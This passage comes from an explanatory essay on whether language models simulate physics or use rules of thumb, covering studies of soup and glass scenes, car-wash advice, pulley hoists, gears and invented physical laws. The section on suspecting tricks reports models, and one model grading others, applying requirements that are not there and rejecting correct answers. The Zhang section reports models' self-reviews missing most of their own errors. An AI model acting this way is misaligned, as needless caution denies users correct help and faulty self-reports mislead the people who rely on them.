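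| Scene | Right answer | People | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup on the stove, Ali turns on the stove | Gets warmer | 85% | Right |
| Soup on the table, Ali turns on the stove | Gets colder | 31% | Wrong |
| Full glass on the table, Ali knocks it over | Table is wet | 95% | Right |
| Empty glass on the table, Ali knocks it over | Table is dry | 62% | Wrong |
| Glass on the table, Ali bumps the table | Breaks | 75% | Right |
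| Glass on the floor, Ali bumps the table | Doesn't break | 64% | Wrong |
| Box floating in water, Ali puts a bowling ball in it | Sinks | 100% | Right |
| Box floating in water, Ali puts a tennis ball in it | Floats | 73% | Wrong |

On average, people were right 93% of the time when an action had its usual effect on an object's state, but 77% of the time when a small change prevented that effect. For changes of position, the figures were 86% and 68%.

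The compass items were harder still. If Ali turns around, a painting that was in front of him is now behind him, but a painting that was north of him is still north of him. Someone using the rule of thumb that turning around reverses directions would get "in front of" right and "north of" wrong. People averaged 50% on compass items about nearby things like paintings and 61% on those about distant things like cities. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that people think of a city on a map, where north is fixed, but think of a painting in a room, where they seldom consider compass directions.

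When the researchers repeated questions that participants in a second group had got wrong, the participants tended to get them wrong again, so people weren't simply guessing.

### Errors or reasonable readings

A narrator who says that Ali turned on the stove seems to imply that the stove matters to the soup, just as mentioning a wet floor in a story gives readers a reason to predict a fall. Someone who answers "warmer" may have assumed that Ali was about to heat the soup, which is a sensible way to read a story. The instructions also encouraged this reading by asking for the most likely word or phrase to fill the blank, not for what would physically happen.

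This excuses more on some items than on others. The soup question has no option like "stays the same" and doesn't give the soup's starting temperature. Soup on a table gets colder if it was hot, but warmer if it came from the fridge. The answer key counts "colder" as right for soup, and for steak, chicken and fish in a later version of the item, although a cook might well have just taken raw chicken out of the fridge. It would therefore be unfair to treat every "warmer" answer as a failure to understand stoves.

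The objection is weaker for an item in which a glass is on the table and Ali bumps the lamp. The options are "breaks" and "doesn't break", so a reader who thinks the lamp is irrelevant has a suitable answer. But the problem returns in a similar item that asks for the cause. The wine in a glass on the table doesn't spill, and the reader chooses whether Ali bumped the lamp or the table. Only 52% of people chose the lamp, the answer marked correct. People often bump tables without spilling anything, and a writer has more reason to mention that the wine didn't spill if something might have spilled it.

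Some of the answers marked correct favour the usual story. In the answer key, a glass on a table breaks when Ali bumps the table, but most bumps don't break anything. A model that had learned that glasses in stories break would therefore score higher on this question than one that simulated a light bump.

Wrong answers to the compass items are the hardest to excuse. The painting is still north of Ali after he turns around, whatever the narrator implies by mentioning the turn, and "North of" is one of the options.

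Comparing the two framings helps show whether a wrong answer comes from a lack of knowledge or a misleading question. When told that the soup got colder, 95% of people placed it on the table, so most of them evidently knew that a stove doesn't heat soup across a room. Gemma 3 27B still chose the stove. In the outcome framing alone, that answer could come from a reasonable reading of the question, but giving it in both framings suggests that the association between soup and stoves outweighed the stated facts.

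*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026) supports the objection with a different set of questions. It found that people and weaker models both had particular trouble with questions that invite a reasonable inference, and it argues that earlier work overestimated people and underestimated models.

### Which parts of the network respond to the details

Studdiford and Lupyan also wrote six scenes in 16 versions each, changing only the object. A third group of 175 people answered these. They were fairly accurate when the food on the table was stew, close to chance when it was rice, and mostly wrong when it was broth. The frequency of short word sequences in text didn't explain these differences.

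To find out why some models make similar errors, the researchers looked at attention heads. These are the many small components in each layer that carry out attention. The researchers sorted the heads by whether they affect the answer more through the relation in a scene, such as "North", or through incidental content, such as "painting". For each head, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on a scene, such as the painting north of Ali, and measure *D*, the score for the right answer minus the score for the wrong one.
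2. Run it on a scene with different content but the same right answer, such as a statue north of Ali. Put the head's activation from this run into the original run, and measure how much *D* falls.
3. Do the same with a scene that has a different relation and a different right answer, such as the painting south of Ali.
4. Repeat this with three changes of each kind, average the results over all the scenes, and take the difference:

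sensitivity to content = average fall in *D* from swapping content − average fall in *D* from swapping the relation

The heads with the highest values are content-sensitive, and those with the lowest are abstraction-sensitive. (To save computation, the researchers estimated each head's direct effect on *D* instead of running the whole network for every swap. They found that such estimates agreed well with the effects of actually removing heads.)

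They then switched off growing numbers of heads of one kind, up to half of all the heads in the network, and measured how well the model's answers still correlated with people's accuracy. In Gemma 4 12B, the correlation was about 0.20 lower after switching off content-sensitive heads than after switching off abstraction-sensitive ones, and about 0.21 lower than after switching off random heads. Across 15 open-weight models, the differences were 0.14 and 0.12. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads therefore reduced the match with people about as much as switching off random ones.

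This is good evidence about why these models resemble people. The models are sensitive to details that shouldn't matter, people are sensitive to many of the same ones, and the resemblance depends on the attention heads that carry those details. The result is partly expected for the six scenes with 16 versions, because the relation stays the same within each scene and only the object can make one version harder than another.

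The result is less informative about how a model gets an answer right. Across the 15 models, removing the content-sensitive heads lowered accuracy slightly more than removing the abstraction-sensitive heads, the opposite of what we would expect if the abstraction-sensitive heads alone computed the physics. The content-sensitive heads may carry distractions but also useful knowledge, such as whether an object is made of glass.

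Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday causal reasoning, in people and in models, is more like pattern matching than like using an abstract world model. By pattern matching they mean that the whole content of a scene calls up knowledge at several levels of abstraction. This is broader than stereotyped narrative, because such pattern matching can respond to the facts that matter as well as to the usual story. They don't deny that models can form abstract representations, and they suggest that other training or tasks might produce more suitable ones.

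The researchers' internal evidence also leaves out the most accurate models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1. They used both through online services, so they couldn't switch off any attention heads, although DeepSeek has published R1's weights. Both models scored well above people but matched people's errors less closely than some weaker models did. DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning for the scenes that people found harder, even after the researchers controlled for category and framing. It may also have tended towards the usual outcome at first, then corrected this by working through the scene in writing.

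### Trick scenes

One trick question resembles the earlier scene with Anna's ball and upside-down cup. Anna puts a marble in a cup, turns the cup upside down on the table, and then puts the cup in the microwave. The marble stays on the table, as the ball did, but in the usual story it would end up in the microwave. Versions of this puzzle are common online, so a current model could answer it from memory. The puzzle is more useful as a template, because small changes can alter the answer. If the cup has a lid, for example, the marble ends up in the microwave.

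SimpleBench has more than 200 questions meant to be easy for people, including trick questions and questions about space, time and social situations. Nine people averaged 83.7%, though they answered only some of the questions, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 41.7%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led an earlier SimpleBench leaderboard with 76.4%, and Claude Fable has since scored 81.9%.

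The remaining gap of 1.8 points is too small to be meaningful. With about 200 questions, a score near 82% has a standard error of about 2.7 points, and nine people are a small sample. SimpleBench's makers still conclude that memorised knowledge and "approximate reasoning retrieval" are not always enough to answer basic questions. They used the same words when the best models were much further behind.

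SimpleBench includes questions about social situations, so its scores don't measure physical prediction alone. The scores also can't show whether a model treats questions in general as tricks, a habit that helps on a test full of trick questions.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, someone asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash their car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The company Opper AI then tried the question on 53 models, and only five got it right consistently, according to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

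Advising someone whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away requires a simple physical prediction. If the owner walks, the car stays behind and can't be washed, however short the distance. A model that follows the usual advice about short trips will still recommend walking.

The models' answers don't support the idea that they assumed the car was already at the car wash. A defender could argue that they may have assumed this because nobody would ask the question unless walking were a real option. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gives examples from Gemini and DeepSeek. One answer calls the question trickier than it sounds, recommends walking, and gives difficulty walking as the only reason to drive. A model that had assumed the car was already there would have no reason to discuss driving it.

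Li and colleagues measured how much the distance and the need for the car each affected the answer. They took seven open-weight models and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for a trip to the car wash and a trip to a coffee shop. The models answered without writing out any reasoning. For a distance *d*, the score is

*s*(*d*) = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

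A positive score favours walking. For coffee, it should start positive and turn negative as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be negative at every distance. In all seven models, however, the car-wash scores followed nearly the same curve as the coffee scores, only lower:

*s*(*d*) for the car wash ≈ *s*(*d*) for coffee + *δ*, where *δ* is a negative constant

Qwen3-32B favoured walking 10 metres for coffee by about 4,400 to 1, and walking 10 metres to the car wash by about 130 to 1. It first preferred driving to the car wash at 2 kilometres. The need for the car had some influence, but the model weighed it against the short distance instead of ignoring the distance.

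GPT-OSS-120B correctly preferred driving in all six wordings of the car-wash question, but its score also depended on distance. It favoured walking 10 metres for coffee by only about 2.5 to 1, so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer. A right answer to one question is therefore weak evidence of simulation. This result concerns single-run answers from open-weight models, though, and a model that writes out its reasoning may take the car's location into account.

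A model's answer can depend heavily on what it writes first. Jo (*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question 20 times, and it never recommended driving, the correct answer. Adding facts about the user's car to the prompt, including where it was parked, raised the success rate to 30%. Instructing the model to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised the rate to 85%. Jo suggests that stating the task makes it explicit that the car has to be there. The model evidently contained the relevant knowledge but didn't use it when answering directly.

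The improvement depended on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same instructions worked in all 100 trials on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 when used alone, but in at most 30% of trials inside a longer prompt of the kind used in a product. With one version of the longer prompt, the model recommended driving in 6 of 20 trials, but mentioned that the car had to be there in only 2 of those 6. In 5 other trials, it mentioned this but didn't recommend driving.

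### Suspecting a trick that isn't there

A model could learn from the publicity to answer "drive" whenever someone mentions a car wash, and then give the wrong advice to someone who wants to walk there to buy a gift card. Driving isn't always the right answer to questions about cars, either. *BrainBench* (2026) includes a question from a car owner whose battery is dead and who asks whether to drive to the shop for a new one.

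Li and colleagues therefore built 100 minimal pairs. One version of each scene has an unstated requirement that rules out the tempting choice, and the other doesn't. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the better choice in each version. Pairs also had to pass checks on confidence, naturalness and wording. The car-wash pair is not among the 100 because it failed this screening.

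The researchers score a model by its selectivity:

selectivity = *p*(cautious choice | requirement applies) − *p*(cautious choice | requirement doesn't apply)

Here the cautious choice is the one that satisfies the requirement, such as driving. A model that always chooses driving is right whenever the requirement applies, but its selectivity is zero. The table shows results for five of the ten models tested in July 2026. The last column covers only scenes like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination.

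| | Cautious when the requirement applies | Cautious when it doesn't apply | Cautious when an object must be there |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 28% |
| People | 96% | 10% | not reported |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score when the requirement applied, so an ordinary test of trick questions would rank it first. It came fourth when both versions counted. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than people, scoring 0.876 to their 0.867. The comparison slightly favors people because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenes.

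The best of these models almost never missed hidden requirements, but they still applied nonexistent requirements more often than people did. They could have been treating the question as a trick or generally preferring the safer option, and the scores don't show which. Either way, the models changed most of their answers when one word changed, which would not happen if they were following a fixed story about short trips.

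Newer models have come out since July. Few of the errors in Humanity's First Exam came from answering a familiar version of a question, so this is probably now a minor problem for the strongest models, at least on short questions.

Prompts that make a model look for hidden requirements can also make it more likely to be overcautious when there are none. Li and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the scene was unavailable, and to check whether its answer would still work. Its accuracy barely changed when the requirement applied, but it made the cautious choice 31 percentage points more often when there was no requirement. Asking four models to list the necessary conditions first did not reliably improve any model's selectivity. Jo's instructions might have a similar drawback, since Jo tested them only on a question whose right answer is "drive".

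Models that grade other models' answers can make this error too. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a description of the hidden requirement and asked it to grade answers to the versions without the requirement. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. When the researchers gave it only the question, the right answer and the response to be graded, it graded all 480 answers in the test correctly.

The marble puzzle also needs a paired version, in which Anna leaves the cup upright and the marble goes into the microwave with it. A model that has learned to treat questions about cups and microwaves as trick questions may still answer that the marble is on the table.

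## Pulleys, and rules of thumb that track physics

Someone lifting an engine out of a car might ask a language model how hard they will have to pull on a particular hoist. The model could apply the rule of thumb that more pulleys make lifting easier, which is usually true, without representing where the rope goes. Because the rule fails mainly on unusual hoists, using it is easy to mistake for simulation.

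### Mechanical advantage

The mechanical advantage of a hoist is the length of rope someone pulls in divided by the height the load rises. If there is no friction and the rope doesn't stretch, it also equals the weight of the load divided by the force needed to lift it.

Suppose a load weighing 100 newtons (about 10 kilograms) hangs from a pulley that can move up and down. A rope runs from the ceiling, down around the pulley, and back up to Ben, who is standing on a platform. Two strands hold up the pulley, so each carries 50 newtons, and Ben has to pull with 50 newtons, which gives a mechanical advantage of 2. To raise the load by one metre, he has to pull in two metres of rope, because both strands must shorten by a metre.

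Ben would rather stand on the floor, so he passes the rope over a second pulley, fixed to the ceiling, and pulls down. Two strands still hold up the load, so he still pulls with 50 newtons. The hoist now has twice as many pulleys but the same mechanical advantage. A third pulley, fixed to the wall so that he can pull sideways, wouldn't change the force either.

Counting pulleys gives the exact answer for an ordinary block and tackle, where the rope starts at the upper block and someone pulls it down from the last pulley. With two pulleys the mechanical advantage is 2, and with four it is 4. The rule works for Ben's second hoist but not for his first and third.

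### Hoists written as drawing code

In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) tested whether models work out how a hoist is connected or rely on a shortcut. They used GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 that takes images, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, all now old. The models received code in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams, instead of pictures. The code gives the coordinates of each rope and pulley.

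In the first study, the models estimated the mechanical advantage of 30 hoists, with true values from 1 to 5. Some hoists had extra pulleys that only redirected the rope. The researchers varied the ceiling height, pulley size and rope thickness to make 810 diagrams, and showed each one five times. They also added code for stray parts that weren't connected to the hoist, and told the models to ignore those parts.

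GPT-4o gave the right number 26% of the time, and the other three models 23% to 24%. Always answering "3" would have scored 20%. Robertson and Wolff report that all four models did significantly better than that. But each model's roughly 4,000 answers were about variations on only 30 hoists, so the evidence is weaker than the number of answers suggests.

The models' estimates tended to be higher for hoists with a higher mechanical advantage. To find out why, the researchers used regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The number of pulleys had the largest effect in all four models. Once the regression included it, the true mechanical advantage had no detectable positive effect in three of the models. In GPT-4o, its effect was less than a third as large as that of the pulley count. Rope thickness and ceiling height made no detectable difference.

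Robertson and Wolff conclude that the models approximated the answer by counting pulleys. That fits the results, but more as a tendency than as a procedure the models followed each time. For Claude 3 Opus and the version of GPT-4 that takes images, all the measured features together explained only about 4% of the variation in individual answers. The regression also left out the stray pulleys, so it doesn't show whether the models excluded them from the count.

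The second study paired each working hoist with a jumble of randomly placed parts that had the same number of pulleys and lines of code, so counting pulleys couldn't help. Models had to choose which had the greater mechanical advantage. They chose the working hoist 81% of the time on average, with an F1 score of 0.80. (F1 combines the share of a model's choices that are right with the share of right options it chooses. It runs from 0 to 1, and guessing between two equally common options gives about 0.5.) Their explanations were often wrong. For example, GPT-4 justified one correct choice by saying that the working hoist had more pulleys, when both diagrams had three.

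A model could pass this test by noticing disorder. In the code for a working hoist, the ropes presumably end at coordinates that match the pulleys, while in a jumble they end elsewhere. The third study therefore used faulty hoists that looked properly connected but passed no force to the weight. Only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were still available in the same versions. GPT-4o chose the working hoist 55% of the time (F1 score 0.46) and Claude 46% (F1 score 0.38).

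GPT-4o's 55% was slightly better than chance, so Robertson and Wolff checked whether it recognised at least some of the working hoists. They had shown it each pair in both left-right orders. A model that recognised a particular hoist should choose it whichever side it was on, but GPT-4o was no more likely to get a pair right in one order if it had got it right in the other.

The third study changed the researchers' conclusion. Their earlier conference abstract, *LLMs have "mental" models* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025), covered only the first two studies and presented them as evidence that models are more than next-token predictors. The full paper concludes that the models may represent roughly where the parts are but not how they connect. Even this may credit the models with too much, since school physics books associate more pulleys with less effort, and a model could have learned the rule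 from them.

### Why both failure and success are ambiguous

The models may have failed in the third study because they couldn't work out the hoists' layout from the TikZ code. To tell whether a rope goes around a pulley, a model has to compare the rope's coordinates with the pulley's centre and radius. A model could understand pulleys well and still get this wrong.

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) shows how to test reading separately from prediction. It checks whether models that take images can read text in its original position and after rotation, then asks them to predict the rotated version from the original. Several models read both versions accurately but got almost none of the predictions right, so misreading wasn't the problem. A researcher could similarly ask a model where each end of a hoist's rope goes, then analyse its answers about force only for the hoists it read correctly.

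The wording may also have misled the models. The third study asked which hoist would move the block with less force, implying that both would move it. A model that accepted this might compare the number of pulleys, find no difference, and guess. The researchers counted "they are equal" as a wrong answer. The study therefore partly tests whether a model will reject a false premise.

A perfect score wouldn't prove simulation either. Ben can find the mechanical advantage of his hoist by counting the strands that hold up the moving pulley, without imagining anything move. This gives the exact answer for a simple hoist with a single rope. A model that counts strands must represent part of the state, because it has to distinguish a strand that supports the load from one that only leads to Ben's hand. It would represent more of the hoist than a model that counts pulleys, but it wouldn't need a transition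 rule.

### Gears, levers and liquids in pictures

Gears also follow an exact rule, which some of Hegarty's participants noticed: neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions. *Is Better Teacher Supervision Enough?* (2026) gives an example of a model applying this rule to three gears in a row. The right-hand gear turns anticlockwise, so the middle one turns clockwise and the left-hand one anticlockwise. A model trained by a different method reversed the direction at the first contact but not at the second. Both models could have produced their answers without representing moving teeth.

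Another common rule is that smaller gears turn faster. It holds for gears that mesh, but not for gears fixed to the same shaft. In *Evaluation of Small Vision-Language Models on Qualitative Mechanical Problems*, Ansah, Banerjee and Ghimire (2026) describe a problem in which a central gear drives two small gears of equal size. The left one is rigidly attached to a larger gear, A, and the right one is B. A and B turn at the same speed, but both models they tested answered that B turns faster because it is smaller.

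Those were small models from 2025, and they answered 37% and 47% of 30 such problems correctly. Each also reached two right answers by bad reasoning. In one case, a model had to say which of three water wheels would turn fastest when water also fell on them from pipes. The answer depends on which side of the axle the water lands on, but the model argued mistakenly from how far the water had fallen and happened to pick the right wheel.

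*Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest early test. It covered 26 vision-language models, using 155 questions about pictures of pulleys, gears, levers, liquids, moving objects and things that might tip over. Nine students did better than the models in all six areas. On pulleys, the students were right nearly 90% of the time and the models about 50%. One model correctly identified the angle of a stool's legs as relevant but answered that splayed legs make it more likely to tip. Another model's answer did not account for the water that stays in a bucket below a hole halfway up.

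Larger models did better overall, but not on gears or liquids. Sun and colleagues suggest that models can't simulate, and that the largest ones do well on pulleys because teaching materials contain many similar diagrams with few parts. Their explanation is plausible, but the results are a weak basis for comparing performance on different machines. The paper's abstract lists gears among the models' worst areas, but according to its appendix, they handle gears better than pulleys. The models' scores also didn't differ significantly between the six areas.

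### Later models

The questions in that test come from a larger set in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024). On the larger set's mechanical questions, which use standard diagrams, the best models scored almost as well as people. OpenAI's o1 scored 85%, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max 86% and people 88%.

The gap between people and models was wider in *SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025), on questions that experts wrote from scratch about how motion passes through a machine. People scored 88%, GPT-4o 60% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%, while guessing would score 25%. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini often applied physics formulas instead of working through the motion. They treat this as a flaw, although a correct formula is a sound shortcut.

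Knowing the right rule may not help a model that misreads the picture. In *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2025), models had to follow motion through gears and belts. GPT-5 solved 15% of the problems when it answered directly and 30% when it first wrote out its reasoning, but there seem to have been only 20 problems, so the improvement amounts to three answers. Zhou and colleagues also wrote instructions for each task, and the ones for gears stated the rules about direction. Across the group of tasks that included gears, dice and paper aeroplanes, these instructions raised the closed models' average score only from 15.2% to 15.3%.

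Results from 2026 depend heavily on the kind of problem. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro lost very few marks on classical mechanics questions with diagrams. *MechBench* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on machines in which several jointed legs move one platform, as in some flight simulators. Leading closed models scored over 95 on the standard questions but only 47 to 60 on the harder ones, which include analysing and designing mechanisms under constraints. The low scores show that knowing a lot about a type of machine isn't enough to work out what a particular one will do, but they don't mean that a model would get Ben's hoist wrong, because these are problems for specialists.

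### How to expose a rule of thumb

A rule of thumb fails when the feature it uses no longer predicts the outcome. To test whether a model is counting pulleys, a researcher can add a pulley that only redirects the rope, which leaves the force unchanged, or untie the rope from the ceiling, which changes the outcome but not the number of pulleys. A model that counts pulleys will wrongly change its estimate in the first case and wrongly keep it the same in the second.

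Li and colleagues used the second method on questions from several areas. They paired 45 of the questions with altered versions that had the same wording but the opposite answer. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions, as we would expect if they recognised the familiar picture and missed the change.

The table below applies both methods to Ben's hoist and adds a hoist that also defeats simple strand counting.

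| Hoist | Pulleys | Strands at the load's pulley | Mechanical advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One moving pulley, Ben pulls up | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| With a fixed pulley, Ben pulls down | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| With three fixed pulleys | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| With one fixed pulley, but the rope's far end untied | 2 | 2 | None, because the rope slips out |
| Three moving pulleys in a chain | 3 | 2 | 8 |

In the last hoist, the load hangs from the first moving pulley. One end of that pulley's rope is tied to the ceiling and the other to the second moving pulley. The second pulley's rope runs from the ceiling to the third, and Ben pulls the free end of the third pulley's rope. If the load weighs 800 newtons, each strand at the first pulley carries 400, each at the second 200, and each at the third 100, so Ben pulls with 100 newtons and the advantage is 8. Counting pulleys gives 3, counting strands at the load gives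 2, and counting strands at all three moving pulleys gives 6. To get 8, a model has to follow the force from one rope to the next or know that each stage doubles the advantage.

A researcher can make that second explanation less likely by mixing stages of different kinds, so that no single rule covers them all. Describing the hoists in plain words avoids the problem of reading coordinates, and asking for the force in newtons can show which rule the model used. For a load of 100 newtons on the hoist with four pulleys, the right answer is 50 newtons, and an answer of 25 suggests that the model counted pulleys.

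## Premises that contradict what usually happens

A researcher can also change the laws of physics rather than a detail of the scene, such as whether the rope is tied to Ben's hoist. Suppose a prompt says that in a certain world, things stop as soon as nothing is pushing them, and that Lena pushes a sledge across a frozen lake and lets go. In most texts about sledges and ice, the sledge keeps sliding, but in this world it stops beside her.

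A model that simulates would replace its usual transition rule with the stated one and keep the rest of the scene unchanged. But a language model also has a textual prior, meaning the predictions it would make from patterns in its training text before it accounts for the details of a prompt. Here the prior favours a sliding sledge. A model that relies on it too heavily will predict the usual outcome even though the prompt has ruled it out.

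### The same scene under different rules

*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes such tests by treating a task as a function that depends on a world as well as an input. In symbols, with *x* for the scene and *w* for the rules that hold in it:

answer = *f*(*w*, *x*)

The researcher keeps the input *x* the same, changes the rules *w*, and compares the model's accuracy under the usual rules and the new ones. If the two sets of rules always give different answers, a model that always predicts the usual outcome scores 100% under the usual rules and 0% under the new ones. A model that can apply any stated rule equally well gets the same score under both.

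A lower score under the new rules can have other causes. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model has to interpret the changed premise and then infer what follows from it, and it can fail at either step. The model has also had far more practice with the usual rules. Similarly, people who add easily in base 10 make mistakes in base 9, even when they understand the system.

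A right answer can be misleading too, because a model could learn to give the opposite of the usual answer to any question about a strange world. That shortcut gives the right answer about Lena's sledge. It fails on questions about things the new rule leaves unchanged, such as whether a stone lying on the shore stays there, and on questions that ask for an amount.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, turned this comparison into a general test of language models. They gave GPT-4 and other models of the time 11 tasks under usual and changed conditions. In a task about the layout of a room, for example, they rotated the compass directions. The models did much worse under the changed conditions, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning, but they mostly still did better than chance. The researchers also checked whether the models had understood each changed condition.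 GPT-4 usually had, so misreading the premise doesn't explain most of its errors. Researchers still use the method on newer models.

### A world where force sets speed

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three unfamiliar systems of physics. Newer models have since overtaken all three models. In the simplest system, force equals mass times velocity (*F* = *mv*), whereas in Newton's physics it equals mass times acceleration (*F* = *ma*).

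Suppose someone pulls a 2-kilogram block along a frictionless track with a steady force of 1 newton. Under *F* = *mv*, in suitable units, the block moves at *F*/*m*, or 0.5 metres per second, from the moment the pull begins. Under *F* = *ma*, it starts from rest and gains 0.5 metres per second every second. The distance after a time *t* is therefore

*F* = *mv*: distance = (*F*/*m*) × *t*, which is 5 metres after 10 seconds and 10 metres after 20

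*F* = *ma*: distance = ½ × (*F*/*m*) × *t*², which is 25 metres after 10 seconds and 100 metres after 20

Pulling for twice as long moves the block twice as far in Zhang's world and four times as far in ours. The table compares the two sets of laws in Zhang's five scenes, ignoring air resistance.

| Scene | *F* = *mv* | Newton |
|---|---|---|
| A steady pull lasts twice as long | Twice the distance | Four times the distance |
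| A stone falls from a tower twice as tall | Twice the time | 1.41 times the time |
| The same pull moves a block twice as heavy over the same distance | Twice the time | 1.41 times the time |
| Someone throws a ball off a cliff | It drops straight down | It flies outward in a curve |
| Two people pull a block in opposite directions, and one lets go | It moves at full speed at once | It gathers speed |

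Zhang gave the models 12 observations in plain words, such as that a block stops as soon as it is no longer pulled, and they had to work out rules that explained them all. This is harder than the question about Lena's sledge, because a model has to discover the rule before it can apply it.

In each run, the model wrote its rules, made them more precise, used them to predict the new scenes, and reviewed its work for mistakes. Each of these four stages took place in a new session, which received only the text from earlier stages. When writing the rules, the model could not use words such as "acceleration" or "mass", even to say that they didn't apply. Each model did five runs in each world, for 15 runs per world. To pass, a run had to succeed at the first three stages, and in two of the worlds the list of rules also had to be well organised.

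| World | Runs that passed | Runs with all predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| *F* = *mv* | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The models predicted events under *F* = *mv* much better than the six passes suggest. Three of GPT-5.5's runs failed only because its rules were badly organised. Zhang found that the rules in four of Gemini's five runs had reintroduced *F* = *ma*, but three of those runs still made correct predictions. The prediction stage was given only those rules, so the rules can't have been thoroughly Newtonian.

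In three scenes of each run, the models had to predict a ratio, and none of these 45 predictions matched Newton's ratio. This is good evidence that the models could apply an unfamiliar rule instead of predicting what usually happens. It doesn't show that they simulated a moving block, because they could have derived each ratio from the rule with a line of algebra.

### Aristotle's mechanics and Decay World

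Aristotle held that heavy things fall faster than light ones and that a pushed cart stops because nobody is pushing it any more. Language models are trained on many texts about these ideas, most of which explain why the ideas are wrong. Zhang gave the models 12 observations that fit Aristotle's account, again without naming it.

In some errors, the models clearly reverted to modern physics, as when Claude described objects as "denser", a concept the instructions had banned. Other errors were less clear. Claude once predicted that a feather would fall straight down in a chamber with no air. Zhang counted this as an error because Aristotle thought a vacuum was impossible, but none of the 12 observations mentions a vacuum, so the models could not have inferred that one was impossible.

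Gemini twice predicted that an arrow would fall straight down as soon as it left the bow. Zhang lists this among the ways Newton's physics influenced the answers, but in Newton's physics the arrow would keep flying. Gemini seems instead to have overextended the rule that things stop when nobody pushes them, even though one of the observations described an arrow in flight.

In Decay World, every quantity that an observer can measure directly loses 1% of its value each second:

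value after *t* seconds = starting value × 0.99ᵗ

A flywheel that starts at 200 radians per second and loses 1% of its speed each second turns at 200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 73, radians per second after 100 seconds. According to Zhang, the most common mistake was to assume that the energy decays at this rate and to calculate the measured quantity, here the speed, from the energy. A flywheel's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so if the energy fell by 1% per second, the speed would fall by only about half a percent per second, and the flywheel would still be turning at about 121 radians per second after 100 seconds.

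Each run included four numerical predictions, for a total of 60. All 60 had the right direction of change, but 23 had the wrong ratio. Zhang concludes that the models applied this world's physics qualitatively but reverted to standard physics when they calculated amounts.

Predicting the right direction of change is weak evidence, however. Pendulums, hot tea and spinning wheels run down in ordinary life too, so a model that followed the usual course of events would also predict this. Likewise, a block travels further in 20 seconds than in 10 under both Newton's law and *F* = *mv*, so only the ratio of the distances distinguishes the two.

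The wrong ratios are stronger evidence, but some may have come from faulty rules rather than faulty predictions. Eight of the 15 runs failed at the first stage, most often because the model didn't infer that the same rate applied to swinging, cooling, spinning and orbiting. A model that wrote down different rates would get wrong ratios even if it applied its rules perfectly. Only three runs reached the prediction stage with rules that had passed both earlier checks. All three got at least one prediction wrong, which supports Zhang's explanation, but three runs is a small sample.

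One of the four numerical questions may also lack a single right answer. It asks how far a marble's orbit shrinks in a minute, and the answer key reduces the radius by 1% per second. Gravity works normally in Decay World, so the marble should speed up as its circular orbit shrinks. But its speed should also fall by 1% per second, because an observer can measure speed as well as radius.

Zhang describes the results as patterns in 45 runs, not as estimates of how often each model would succeed. The grading adds uncertainty. A Claude model and a GPT model judged every answer, and a person settled their disagreements. In the first round that a person checked, the Claude judge was right in 10 of 12 disputes about *F* = *mv* but in only 3 of 17 about Aristotle. Nobody rechecked the verdicts on which both judges agreed, so any mistakes they shared are still in the results.

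The models also often failed to catch their own errors. Across the three worlds, 30 runs contained an error in the first three stages, and the model's review reported no error in 22 of them.

### Finding an unfamiliar law by experiment

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2026) let the model choose experiments instead of giving it a list of observations. Their benchmark, NewtonBench, has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, and in each one the model has to recover a hidden equation. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) explains that each task alters a known law, so that the memorised version gives the wrong answer, but keeps the units consistent, so that the new law looks plausible.

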